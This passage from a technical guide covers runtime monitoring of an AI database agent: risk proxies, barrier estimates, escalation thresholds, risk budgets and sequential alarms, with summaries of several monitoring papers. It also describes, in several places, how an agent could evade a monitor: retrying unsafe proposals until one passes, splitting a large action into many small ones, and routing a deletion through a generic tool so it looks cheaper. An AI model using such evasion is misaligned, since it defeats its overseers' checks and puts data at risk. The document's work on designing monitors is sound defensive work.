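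The firm can check whether the proxy leaves something out by comparing loss rates between windows that have the same reading but differ in another way, such as task type or language model version. If the rates differ, it does. The firm can never prove that the rates are equal, but with enough windows it can rule out a large difference.

### Estimating the risk from the readings

The simplest estimator is a calibrated score. The firm combines its proxies into one number, runs many test windows without intervening, and counts how often windows with similar scores end in a loss. When the monitor later computes a similar score, it uses that loss rate as its estimate of *r*. The firm doesn't need a theory of how the agent works, but the tests must produce enough losses to estimate the rate.

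#### Inferring hidden states from a sequence of readings

A single reading often fits several situations, but a sequence of readings can help tell them apart. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain, like those Wang and Wei learned, whose states the monitor can measure only through noisy signals. The monitor calculates the probability of each state from the signals so far, then uses those probabilities to average the risk over the states.

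Suppose 1% of the invented agent's windows start from a misread instruction. Those windows have a 10% risk of loss, and all others have a 0.01% risk. In a misread window, half of the steps are bulk deletions, compared with 5% in other windows. Before any reading, *r* is 0.11%. If the first step is a bulk deletion, the probability of a misread instruction rises from 1% to 9%, and *r* rises to 0.93%. If the second step is also a bulk deletion, the probability rises to 50% and *r* to 5%. These two readings lower the barrier *B* from 0.96 to −0.70.

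*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines two standards for such estimates. The *ideal* monitor has the smallest average squared error possible with the same observations. If the model is correct, averaging over the states gives this monitor. The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular window, because different states can produce the same signals. A *cautious* monitor's risk estimate is at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every sequence of observations.

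A learned model is never exactly correct, so they replace each of its probabilities with an interval that narrows as data comes in. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals gives, so it doesn't underestimate the risk if the true model is among them. For the invented agent, suppose the firm knows only that between 0.5% and 2% of windows start from a misread instruction. After one bulk deletion, the monitor reports an *r* of 1.7%, which is over the limit, although the estimate based on 1% was just under it.

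Skurka and colleagues tested both versions in simulations, including an aircraft landing on a runway with ground traffic and one robot avoiding another. In one of the robot simulations, a plain hidden Markov model gave a lower risk than the ideal monitor for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval version almost never did. Most of the plain model's errors were small, but it made large ones in a test built to include some very unlikely situations. It had been trained on so few examples of these that it estimated some high risks as low, which is a worrying error when monitoring for rare harm. The interval version's estimates were still cautious in these situations because its intervals were wide.

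The interval version took about 20 milliseconds per estimate in another robot simulation, against 1.8 for the plain model, though neither would delay a database agent much. More seriously, the guarantee depends on having the right states. When the researchers withheld some state variables in a simple board game, the interval version also underestimated the risk for a significant number of sequences. On the largest simulations, every method they tested gave estimates far from the ideal. Their method also assumes that the designer knows the possible states and which moves between them can occur, and nobody has such a list for a language model agent.

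#### Taking the lowest barrier

If the probabilities of the hidden states are unknown, the monitor can compute the barrier for every state that fits the readings and use the lowest. Suppose a deletion has a *B* of 2 if a second copy of the data exists and −1 if it does not, and the readings fit both. The lowest barrier is −1, so the monitor escalates. If the firm knew that 99% of such deletions had a second copy, it could average the risk instead, and *B* would be 0.96. Using the lowest barrier does not require justifying the 99%, but it can cause many false alarms.

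Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study the same idea for single actions. Their monitor allows an action only if it is safe in every state that the observations cannot exclude. They also prove a limit that applies to any monitor. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the probability of allowing the action when it is unsafe, β is the probability of withholding it when it is safe, and δ measures how well the readings separate the two states. If the readings look the same in both, δ is 0. If they never overlap, δ is 1.

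Suppose the firm wants α to be at most 1%. If its readings contain no information about the second copy, the monitor has to withhold at least 99% of the safe deletions. With a δ of 0.6, it still has to withhold at least 39%. The proof depends only on the readings, so a better estimator can't lower these minimums. The firm could lower them by using a better proxy, such as a log that shows whether the second copy exists. It could also remove the dangerous state by backing up every table before the agent may delete from it.

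The paper contains proofs rather than experiments, but simple arithmetic illustrates two of its warnings. The first is that an agent can keep making different unsafe proposals until one passes. If a test lets through 5% of unsafe actions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after 50. Wan and colleagues therefore want the monitor to fix the whole set of allowed actions before it receives a proposal. The second warning concerns monitors that track several quantities. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% interval, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is 51%.

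#### Predicting the risk of a proposed action

An agent's next command can change the risk more than anything it has done so far. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a separate risk for each action the system could take, without first working out the hidden state. In one test, a controller chose insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes, whose meals it could not observe. Every three minutes, it used the last 24 minutes of data to predict the risk of each possible dose. It ruled out doses with a predicted risk above 0.25 and chose the best remaining dose. If none remained, it chose the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

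The predicted risk fell on the same side of the 0.25 threshold as the realised risk in 98.12% of steps. Liu and colleagues calculated the realised risk by putting the next glucose reading into the same formula that the controller uses for its predictions. As they point out, this checks the controller against its own target, not against an independent medical judgement. The agreement therefore shows that the controller can predict the next reading, but not that the formula measures danger to the patient.

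Adult patients spent 82.0% of the time in the healthy glucose range, the highest share among the seven controllers compared. But they also spent 4.2% of the time with glucose too low, versus about 2% under three of the other controllers.

The invented firm's count of records in queued commands is a proxy of this kind because it depends on what the agent is about to do. To avoid the same circularity, the firm has to compare its score with actual data losses, not with a second score computed from the same readings.

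#### Separating the sources of risk

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more ambitious estimator meant to infer where the risk comes from. Its hidden state has a fast part, which follows the system's current interaction with its surroundings, and three slow parts, which represent risk from the system's data, hardware and models. The monitor predicts the next interaction, compares the prediction with what happens, infers which parts could explain the difference, and updates its model.

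The paper does not claim that the effects of these sources are "uniquely identifiable from behavior alone". For example, an agent may start deleting the wrong records because of a faulty data source or a faulty model update, and its commands could look the same in both cases. According to one of the paper's theorems, the monitor can tell the sources apart if, roughly, each source leaves a different trace in the observations and there are at least as many separate measurements as the hidden state has dimensions.

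Another result gives the number of observations needed to choose between two possible sources. If a fault shifts the signal by about as much as the noise does, about 40 independent observations are enough for a 95% chance of choosing correctly. An agent's consecutive actions are rarely independent, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge, so the real number would be higher.

CENTRY's illustrative example can explain the method but can't establish that its ratings track harm. The plan for training CENTRY is more useful to a designer. It relies on a database of past behaviour whose causes people have established by experiment, audit or investigation. CENTRY's own explanations may enter the database as provisional records, but they become training examples only once other evidence supports them, so that the monitor isn't trained on its own unverified output.

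The invented firm needs only the total risk to decide whether to escalate. The source of the risk matters later, when somebody has to fix the problem.

### A proxy tested in video games

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* is an early paper that tests a proxy against measurements of the hidden quantity. It defines the true criticality of a moment as the average number of points an agent would lose if random moves replaced its next few moves. Measuring this requires replaying the game many times from the same moment, which is far too slow during play. The proxy is the gap between the agent's ratings of its best and worst available moves, which takes almost no time to compute.

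The researchers used two agents, named APE-X and A3C after their training methods, and two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. They collected 1,000 pairs of proxy and true values for each combination. High proxy values are rare in ordinary play, so they chose half of the moments to cover the proxy's whole range. They used 800 of the pairs, after dropping the 5% with the highest proxy values, to compute an upper bound that should hold for 95% of the true values at each proxy level. The bound held for 93% to 100% of the remaining 200 pairs, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random moves.

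This is good evidence that the bound works in the same game with the same agent. The proxy was only loosely related to true criticality, and for one agent in Pong, true criticality did not rise steadily with the proxy. Using a bound instead of an average makes up for such noise but also makes some harmless moments look dangerous.

If the proxy were unrelated to the danger, about 5% of its readings just before destruction would be among the highest 5% of all readings. In 100 games of Beamrider, the actual share was 22% for APE-X and 47% for A3C. A reviewer who saw only the highest 5% of readings for APE-X would therefore have missed the last moment before destruction in 78% of cases. The abstract gives only the 47% figure, and states that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. But nobody intervened in these games, so they don't show how many losses a person would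 have prevented.

The warning also came very late. The researchers converted the proxy into a safety margin, the number of random moves the agent could make before its expected loss passed a set tolerance. At the stricter of two tolerances, APE-X's margin averaged 0.97 moves over the whole game. It was still about average, at 0.99, four steps before destruction, and it reached zero only at the last step. The warning came earlier for A3C, whose margin was 0.82 four steps before destruction, against an average of 3.09. But Atari agents typically make about 15 moves a second, so four steps is roughly a quarter of a second. A proxy that warns this late could trigger an automatic stop, but a person would not have time to decide what to do.

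### Guardrails trained on outcomes

A guardrail is software that checks an AI model's output and blocks or changes it. Many classify text as acceptable or not. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead trained a guardrail on the consequences of actions and tested it in a simulator where a language model steers a car around obstacles.

The ReGuard guardrail is a small language model that reads a text description of the car's surroundings. During training, it received the car's distance from the nearest obstacle or road edge after each move. From these distances, it learned to estimate how close the car would come to a crash if it took the best evasive action from then on. This estimate is a barrier in the control-theory sense. ReGuard also learned which way to steer when the estimate was negative.

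For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained two other guardrails to steer safely using labels for single actions. One guardrail's labels came from another language model, which judged whether each action would keep the car safe, and the other's came from a program with access to the simulator's true state. They also used several general language models as guardrails without special training. Each guardrail then steered the car itself.

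| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail trained on that program's labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Guardrail trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two guardrails trained on labels used the same kind of training, but the one with accurate labels succeeded almost twice as often. The weakness was therefore in the judgements, not in the text format. More recent language models might judge the driving better, but a designer would still have to check their judgements against outcomes.

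ReGuard worked less well as a monitor than as a driver. It approved 99% of the actions it could recover from, but it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempt failed. Because it overestimated its ability to rescue the car, a firm that relied on its alarms would miss many dangerous actions.

A further test compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail for text. LlamaGuard was not built for driving, so Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent model on labels showing whether each action led to a crash at the next step. The comparison is therefore between a long horizon and a very short one, rather than between outcomes and text. The equivalent model could only stop the car, so the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Pairing the model with the good driver from the second row of the table did not help much either. The model's labels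 were correct but covered only the next step, so it usually raised the alarm when the crash was already unavoidable.

The advantage also depends on the task. In a simulated shop, the guardrail had to keep a shopping cart under a $50 budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's small model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few for a firm conclusion, but training on outcomes did no better than using GPT-4o, a larger model with no special training. Training on outcomes also requires a simulator that reports them reliably, and Pandya and colleagues note that many kinds of agent still lack one.

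### The calibration table for the database agent

The invented firm's copy of its database is such a simulator. The firm combines its two proxies into a score, then runs 20,000 test windows with no monitor or reviewer and records which ones end in an irrecoverable loss. Ordinary work would produce few losses, so the firm includes many more hard tasks than the agent normally gets. It sorts the windows into three bands by score.

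| Score band | Test windows | Losses | Estimated *r* | *B* | 95% interval for *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15,000 | 3 | 0.02% | 1.70 | 1.23 to 2.38 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.59 to 1.57 |
| High | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.09 |

The score rises with the risk, and the loss rate in the high band is 100 times that in the low band. The high band's whole interval is below zero, so the firm can be fairly confident that these windows are over its limit on average. The middle band appears to be within the limit, but the true risk there could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.26%, so the critical value has to allow for error in the estimate.

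Precision depends much more on the number of losses than on the number of windows. The high band has the fewest windows but the narrowest interval, because it has 20 losses. If the firm ran ten times as many middle-band windows and found 40 losses, the estimate would still be 1.00, but the interval would shrink to between 0.87 and 1.15. Skurka and colleagues sample more where their intervals are still wide. If the firm did the same, it would use its next test runs on the middle band rather than on more low-scoring windows.

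A band's loss rate is an average, so it can hide a few very dangerous windows, and more data of the same kind won't reveal them. The firm would expect four losses in 4,000 windows if every window had a 0.1% risk, but also if 40 windows had a 10% risk and the rest had none. In the second case, the monitor would miss all 40, even though its estimate for the band was perfectly calibrated. To find such windows, the firm has to examine the four losses for something they have in common that the score leaves out.

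The other problem is the mix of tasks. If hard tasks are riskier than ordinary ones with the same score, the table overstates the risk in daily work. A lower true risk would be welcome, because at 0.02%, 10,000 low-scoring windows a day would bring two losses. But the table could also understate the risk of tasks that the tests did not include. The firm can check Prentice's condition, which requires windows with the same score to have the same loss rate whatever the task.

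Suppose the firm now tests 4,000 middle-band windows in which the agent moves data to a new table format, and 16 of them end in a loss. The loss rate is 0.4% and *B* is 0.40. If the risk were the same in both sets of tests, there would be only about a 1% chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 and 16. Combining the two sets would give a *B* of 0.60, which is too low for the original tasks and too high for the new ones. More runs of the original tests would not have revealed this difference in risk. The firm should give the new tasks their own row or find a proxy that explains the difference.

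## Setting the critical value

The invented firm can now estimate *B*, but it still has to decide how low the estimate may fall before the monitor calls the database administrator. This critical value has to be above zero, but a very high one would send the administrator too many harmless cases. The firm can calculate it from its risk limit, the cost of a review, or the number of cases its staff can handle, and these methods can give different values.

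### The limit plus allowances

The firm starts at zero, where *r* equals the tolerated 1%, and adds an allowance for estimation error. Suppose the true barrier is normally distributed around the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.3. In risk terms that is a factor of two, so in about two-thirds of windows the true *r* lies between half and twice the estimate. Only errors that make a window look safer than it is matter here. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre, so the allowance is

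1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49.

A window with an estimate of exactly 0.49 has a 5% chance of being past the limit, and a window with a higher estimate has a smaller chance.

The 0.3 has to describe how the true barrier varies for a given estimate. Tests more often show how the estimates vary for a given true barrier. The two differ when nearly all windows are safe, because a low estimate is then more likely to be a bad estimate of a safe window.

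The other allowance is for delay. If the agent keeps working after the alarm, the barrier can keep falling until the administrator acts. Suppose it can fall by at most 0.02 per step and the administrator needs 10 steps to respond. This adds 0.20, so the critical value is 0.69, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.2%. If the agent pauses at once, no allowance is needed and the critical value is 0.49, or an *r* of about 0.32%. The 10 steps are only an assumption, and real response times may differ.

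The firm has to enforce the 0.02 limit, because a single bulk deletion could lower the barrier by far more than that. The figure is realistic only if large commands wait in a queue where the monitor reads them before they run. A pause also has to stop work the agent has already started, or the barrier will keep falling while the agent is idle.

The choice between critical values of 0.49 and 0.69 makes no difference for the firm's three original score bands, but it matters for finer estimates. The windows in which the agent moves data to a new table format have an estimated *B* of 0.40. They are probably within the limit, but given this error, each has a 9% chance of being past it, so the monitor escalates them under either value.

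### How nuclear plants set their trip points

Nuclear engineers have long had to set thresholds for a margin that they can't measure directly. In a pressurised-water reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel rods. In a boiling crisis, a rod gives off so much heat that a layer of steam covers its surface. Steam removes heat poorly, so the rod can quickly overheat and be damaged. The margin is the ratio of the heat flow that would cause the crisis to the actual heat flow, and the plant computes it from temperature, pressure, coolant flow and power.

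When the computed margin gets too small, an automatic system shuts the reactor down, or trips it. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which describes one reactor design, lists a low ratio and low coolant flow as separate trip conditions, so a loss of flow can trip the reactor even if the computed ratio is still acceptable. The invented firm could similarly escalate every command that drops a whole table, whatever the barrier estimate.

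The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on choosing trip points, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), cites a regulation that requires a setting at which automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. In their safety analysis, engineers assume that protection starts when a quantity passes an "analytical limit", which leaves time for the protection to work. They then place the trip point further on the safe side to allow for instrument error. The firm's allowances for delay and estimation error serve the same two purposes.

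The nuclear allowance for error is stricter than the firm's, however. The industry standard that the NRC endorses calls for an interval that covers 95% of random errors with 95% confidence. The confidence level is included because engineers estimate the size of the errors from a limited sample, which may make the instrument look too accurate. The firm treated its 0.3 as known, but if it had estimated this figure from 30 test comparisons, the usual tables for normal errors would replace 1.645 with 2.22, and the allowance would rise from 0.49 to 0.67. With 100 comparisons, it would be 0.58. If there is too little data for a statistical estimate, the standard requires a bounding value and a written reason for it.

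Engineers also have to decide how to combine several errors. The NRC describes a debate about a sensor that may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. Adding the four drifts gives a total of 1%. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%, which assumes that the drifts are independent and partly cancel. The firm would get 0.53 instead of 0.69 if it combined its two allowances the second way. But its delay allowance covers a fall in the barrier that always works against the firm, so the firm should add the two allowances.

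A calculated critical value helps only if it is the one in use. When nuclear operators introduced formal setpoint evaluations, they found that settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations. A software monitor can have the same fault if someone changes the critical value in its configuration file without redoing the calculation.

### What a review costs and saves

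The limit does not take into account what a review costs. A firm that only wanted to minimise its expected costs would escalate a window when

*r* × loss prevented > cost of review.

Suppose an irrecoverable loss costs the invented firm $100,000, and a reviewer who looks at the window in time can prevent 80% of that, or $80,000. A review costs $240, including the administrator's time and the delay to the agent's work. The threshold is then *r* = 240 / 80,000 = 0.3%, which corresponds to a *B* of 0.52.

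The monitor should escalate if either rule calls for it, so the firm uses the higher of the two values.

| After an alarm, the agent | Limit plus allowances | Cost rule | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps working | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| pauses at once | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Without the pause, the limit sets the critical value. At a *B* of 0.69, a review prevents an expected loss of about $163 and costs $240. The firm should pay the difference only if its limit protects something the $100,000 estimate leaves out, such as a legal duty to keep customers' records. If it can't name one, either the limit is too strict or the estimated loss is too low. With the pause, the cost rule sets the critical value instead, by a small margin. A window at 0.50 passes the limit test, but reviewing it still saves about $13 on average.

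The cost rule should use the average *r* across windows with the same estimate. When errors in *B* are symmetrical, this average is higher than the *r* at the centre, because a barrier 0.3 below the centre adds more risk than one 0.3 above it removes. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is 27% higher, which would raise the cost threshold from 0.52 to 0.63. The same rule would still decide in each row of the table, so the example uses the simpler 0.52.

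The 80% figure also depends on the agent pausing until the reviewer arrives. If the agent keeps working, it may finish the damage first. If reviewers could then prevent only half the loss, each review would be worth less and the cost threshold would fall to 0.32. The limit would still require escalation at 0.69, so the gap between the two thresholds would widen.

### Different values for different stakes

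A firm that uses a single critical value treats all data as equally valuable. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that should determine how robust failure detection is: the stakes of the agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do (its affordances). Its examples of irreversible actions include deleting or overwriting data. The paper sets no numerical thresholds, but each factor affects a number that the firm already uses.

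The stakes determine the loss in the cost rule. Suppose the invented firm's tables differ in value and the agent pauses after an alarm:

| Cost of losing the data | *r* at which a review pays | Cost rule, as *B* | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3% | −0.48 | 0.49 |
| $100,000 | 0.3% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| $1 million | 0.03% | 1.52 | 1.52 |

For the cheapest data, reviews would not be worthwhile until the risk was three times the firm's limit, so the limit sets the critical value. For the most valuable data, the monitor would have to escalate every window in the middle score band, where *B* is 1.00. If the firm used a critical value of 1.52 for the whole database, it would send a quarter of the windows in its original tests to the administrator. It should therefore use 1.52 only for windows that touch the most valuable tables.

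Reversibility affects *r*, because the firm counts only losses that no backup can restore. Affordances affect the delay allowance, because an agent that can choose and combine tools freely may cause harm faster than one restricted to a fixed workflow. If the barrier could fall by 0.05 per step instead of 0.02, a ten-step delay would require an allowance of 0.50.

### How many alarms the staff receive

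The number of alarms depends heavily on how rare dangerous windows are. Suppose 10 of the invented agent's 10,000 daily windows are past the limit, and the monitor escalates 90% of those and 1% of the rest.

| | Windows | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Past the limit | 10 | 9 |
| Within the limit | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 escalations, or 8%, involve a window past the limit. The monitor correctly clears 99% of safe windows, but there are 999 safe windows for every dangerous one. To raise the 8% much, the firm has to reduce false alarms, because perfect detection would add only one real case a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 19 escalations, of which 47% would be real.

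The percentage can be low even when the critical value is right. The firm chose its allowance so that a window right at 0.49 has only a 5% chance of being past the limit, and many escalated windows will be near the critical value. False alarms can also be worth reviewing. Each review costs $240. If the hundred safe windows have an average *r* of 0.4%, each review saves an expected $320. If the monitor picked them almost at random and their average *r* is 0.02%, each review saves an expected $16. The firm therefore needs to know the average *r* of its false alarms as well as their number.

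But if each review takes ten minutes, 109 reviews would take staff about 18 hours a day, more than two full shifts. A firm with one administrator on duty might lower the critical value until the workload is manageable. That would not reduce the risk in the unreviewed windows, and more of them would exceed the limit.

Changing one of the quantities behind the critical value is better. An automatic pause removes the delay allowance. A better proxy might reduce the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.2, which would reduce the error allowance from 0.49 to 0.33. A fresh backup before every bulk deletion lowers *r* directly. If these changes are not enough, the firm can give the agent less work. Lowering the critical value would instead expand the agent's autonomy, which Dai and colleagues would allow only where the signals, responses and responsible people are already specified.

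Some designers choose a false-alarm rate first and accept whatever threshold it gives. Marín and Chaudhary set RiskGate's initial thresholds for behavioural drift this way. They simulate 5,000 samples of normal behaviour and choose thresholds that normal behaviour will exceed about 1% of the time. Because RiskGate watches two signals and either can raise an alarm, they allow each signal a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Fixing the false-alarm rate keeps the workload predictable, but the threshold would be the same whether a miss cost $100 or $1 million.

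### Thresholds with a guarantee

The error allowance assumed a normal distribution. Conformal risk control sets a threshold from test data without assuming any particular distribution. The firm first decides what it wants to limit, for example the probability α that a window ends in a loss without having been escalated. For each possible critical value, it counts the test windows in which this would have happened. If there are *m* such windows among *n*, it picks the lowest critical value for which

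(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added ones stand for the next window, which the calculation treats as ending in an unescalated loss. The method then guarantees that the probability of an unescalated loss in the next window is at most α, for any number of tests. It works because raising the critical value never increases the number of unescalated losses.

For rare harm, the guarantee is correct but often too weak to be useful. The invented firm has 20,000 test windows. If it escalates only the high score band, 7 losses in the other two bands go unescalated, and the guaranteed limit is 8 / 20,001, or 0.04%. If it escalates the middle band too, the limit falls to 0.02%. Even with no unescalated losses, the limit could not fall below 1 / 20,001, which still permits one loss every two days at 10,000 windows a day. To guarantee no more than one loss per 100 days on average, the firm would need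 about a million test windows with no unescalated losses.

The guarantee also requires the test windows and the next window to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable. The next window is then no more likely to be bad than any test window. The firm's extra hard tasks broke this condition, though probably in the safe direction. An update to the agent or an attacker who learns from refusals could make the limit too low. The guarantee is also an average, like a score band's loss rate, so it could hold even if nearly all the losses came from one type of task.

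*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses this family of methods to add a safety margin to loss estimates on a fixed schedule. It also points to an adaptive version that adjusts the threshold as outcomes come in, for data that are not exchangeable. The invented firm could make little use of this version because it never learns the outcome of a window that its reviewer stops, and it may discover other losses only months later.

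### Budgets that shrink as the agent acts

A fixed critical value applies to each window separately, so an agent can take many small risks that add up to a large one. Chen proposes giving the agent a budget that shrinks with each risky action. Before an action runs, the monitor estimates how much more harm it could do than a safe alternative, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. This estimate plus a margin for error is the action's reserve. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the action runs and the monitor deducts the reserve. Otherwise, the agent takes the safe alternative or a person decides. The monitor does not restore the reserve to the budget if the action turns out to be harmless.

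A simple version for the invented firm would allow each job a total risk of 1%. After nine windows with an *r* of 0.1% each, 0.1% would remain. A window with an *r* of 0.2% would have passed at the start of the job but would now go to the administrator. Ignoring the other allowances, the critical value would have risen from 0 to 1.

Chen wants the total loss over the whole run to stay within the total reserve with probability at least 1 − α. The monitor divides α among the steps because each step is another chance for an estimate to be too low. With an α of 5% and 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%, which would raise the firm's error allowance from 0.49 to 0.93. The guarantee holds only if each reserve covers the loss with the stated probability, and Chen leaves a full test of that condition to later work.

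Chen tried different budgets on 360 recorded runs in which three language models had proposed commands for maintaining a database.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive command |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

The jump occurs because deleting a table needs a reserve of about 6,400. Once the budget covers that amount, the agent can use nearly all of it on one disastrous command. A budget limits the total risk but does little to prevent a single large risk, so the firm would still need a critical value for each window.

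In a live test, a budget of 500 prevented the entire loss in all 30 runs. But the harmful commands needed reserves of more than 5,000, so a simple ban on them would have worked equally well. The test shows that the software enforces the budget, but not that the reserves are the right size.

An agent might also avoid the budget by making a large action look small. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, while ten $50 coupons needed none because each was below a cap. Chen prevented this by adding up the amounts for the same customer and checking the whole group before any part of it ran. In another test, a command to delete a table got a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000 when the agent sent it through a general-purpose database tool. The monitor had to read the command itself to set the right reserve. The invented firm would need both precautions, since its agent could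 split a deletion into parts or hide it in a script.

### Thresholds learned in operation

RiskGate also adjusts its drift thresholds while it runs. Marín and Chaudhary use a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and favours those that have earned the most reward. Each bandit has seven or eight possible thresholds. It receives these rewards:

| | Action was anomalous | Action was normal |
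|---|---|---|
| Flagged | +1.5 | −2 |
| Allowed | −1 | +0.5 |

A false alarm therefore costs twice as much as a miss. Let *p* be the probability that an action is anomalous. Flagging it earns more on average when

1.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > −*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 50%. RiskGate's rewards thus favour flagging an action only if it is more likely than not to be anomalous.

This contradicts Marín and Chaudhary's stated caution. They write that they would rather overestimate hidden risk and accept some false alarms, and they say these same penalties express that preference. They also say that missed fraud costs far more than blocking a legitimate transaction. The penalties would have to be swapped and set much further apart to reflect this. Under the invented firm's cost rule, preventing a loss is worth about 333 times as much as avoiding a review.

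The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose the firm gave its monitor RiskGate's rewards and counted windows past the limit as anomalous. The monitor that produces 109 escalations a day would earn about 4,758 points. A monitor that never escalated would earn 4,985, because it would lose only 10 points for its misses and avoid 200 points in false-alarm penalties. A bandit that learned from these rewards would tend to choose the threshold that raised the fewest alarms.

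A high penalty for false alarms makes some sense for RiskGate, which blocks actions outright instead of asking a person. One of its other safeguards is that a separate component, the Autopilot, may tighten thresholds but never loosen them, because an attacker might otherwise provoke it into loosening them. The bandit can still loosen a threshold, which Marín and Chaudhary accept because the bandit learns slowly and from evidence.

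For the invented firm, that evidence would arrive too late. RiskGate's bandit gradually discounts old results, so it relies mainly on roughly the last 1,000 decisions. The database agent would make that many in under two and a half hours, but Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the correct labels may take hours to months to arrive. The bandit also has to keep trying thresholds it has rarely used, including lax ones, and trying a lax one on a live database could destroy data. The firm could let the bandit try its thresholds on the test copy and have a person approve any reduction in the critical value.

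## Deciding from a stream of readings

The critical value determines how the monitor acts on one estimate, but a job can run for many windows, and the monitor computes a new estimate for each. Suppose the invented agent's 10,000 daily windows make up 100 jobs of 100 windows each, and the monitor escalates 1% of sound windows. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound job is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

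This matters if an alarm ends the whole job, or if the firm treats it as a sign that the job has gone wrong. In either case, a rule that falsely flags 1% of sound windows falsely flags about 63% of sound jobs. If the reviewer checks only the flagged window and lets the job continue, the firm still has about 100 false alarms a day.

The firm could keep the chance of a false alarm near 1% per job with a stricter rule that escalates only 0.01% of sound windows. If these windows all had the same true barrier, and the estimates scattered around it with a standard deviation of 0.3, the firm would have to lower its critical value from 0.52 to about 0.10. The monitor would then miss many dangerous windows that it now catches. The firm would also have to know the number of windows in advance, but Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that nobody knows beforehand how many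 steps an agent will take.

### Averaging, and clearing an alarm

The monitor can average the risk over recent windows so that one odd reading does not set off an alarm, but averaging delays escalation when the risk rises suddenly. The critical value of 0.52 corresponds to an *r* of 0.3%. Suppose the estimated *r* jumps from 0.02% to 2% and stays there. Without averaging, the monitor escalates the first risky window. With an average over ten windows it escalates the second, and with an average over 50 it escalates the eighth. In the 50-window case, the agent has already completed seven windows at 2% each, with a 13% chance of a loss. Averaging therefore suits slow changes, and the firm should still escalate any single window whose own estimate is below the critical value.

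An estimate that hovers near the critical value can also set off the alarm repeatedly. If the true barrier is exactly 0.52, each new estimate has an even chance of falling below it. Over ten windows, the alarm would start almost three times on average, and the administrator would get a new case each time. The usual remedy is to set separate values for raising and clearing the alarm. The firm might raise it below 0.52 and clear it only above 1.12, two standard deviations higher. Only about 2% of the estimates in this example would then clear the alarm by chance. But a higher clearing value also keeps the agent waiting longer once the danger has passed.

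When the default action is a pause, the monitor should decide whether to clear an alarm by estimating the risk from the commands that will run when the agent resumes. A paused agent issues no new commands, so a proxy that counts recent activity will indicate lower risk even if a dangerous command is still in the queue.

### Evidence that builds up over a job

A job can go wrong without any single estimate falling below the critical value. Windows in the middle score band have a *B* of 1.00, so each passes on its own. A long run of them would still be strange, and might mean the agent has misread its instructions. An evidence process tests for such patterns by combining the readings into one running number. The test stays valid even if someone checks the number after every reading and stops whenever they like.

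Call a window bad if it scores in the middle or high band. In the invented firm's original tests, 5,000 of the 20,000 windows were bad, and those tests included extra hard tasks. The firm's hypothesis is therefore that at most a quarter of the windows in an ordinary job are bad. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. A bad window multiplies it by 1.5 and a good window multiplies it by 0.8. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most

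0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.975.

The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. Seven bad windows in a row bring it to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6.

Ville's inequality, the rule behind the earlier gambling example, limits the false-alarm rate. A gambler without favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The evidence is like the gambler's money, because no window is expected to increase it if the hypothesis is true. A sound job therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, whether it has ten windows or 10,000.

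The inequality gives no guarantee that the alarm will sound when the hypothesis is false. That depends on how many windows are bad:

| Share of bad windows | Windows until the alarm, roughly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 40% | just over 100 |
| 30% | usually no alarm |

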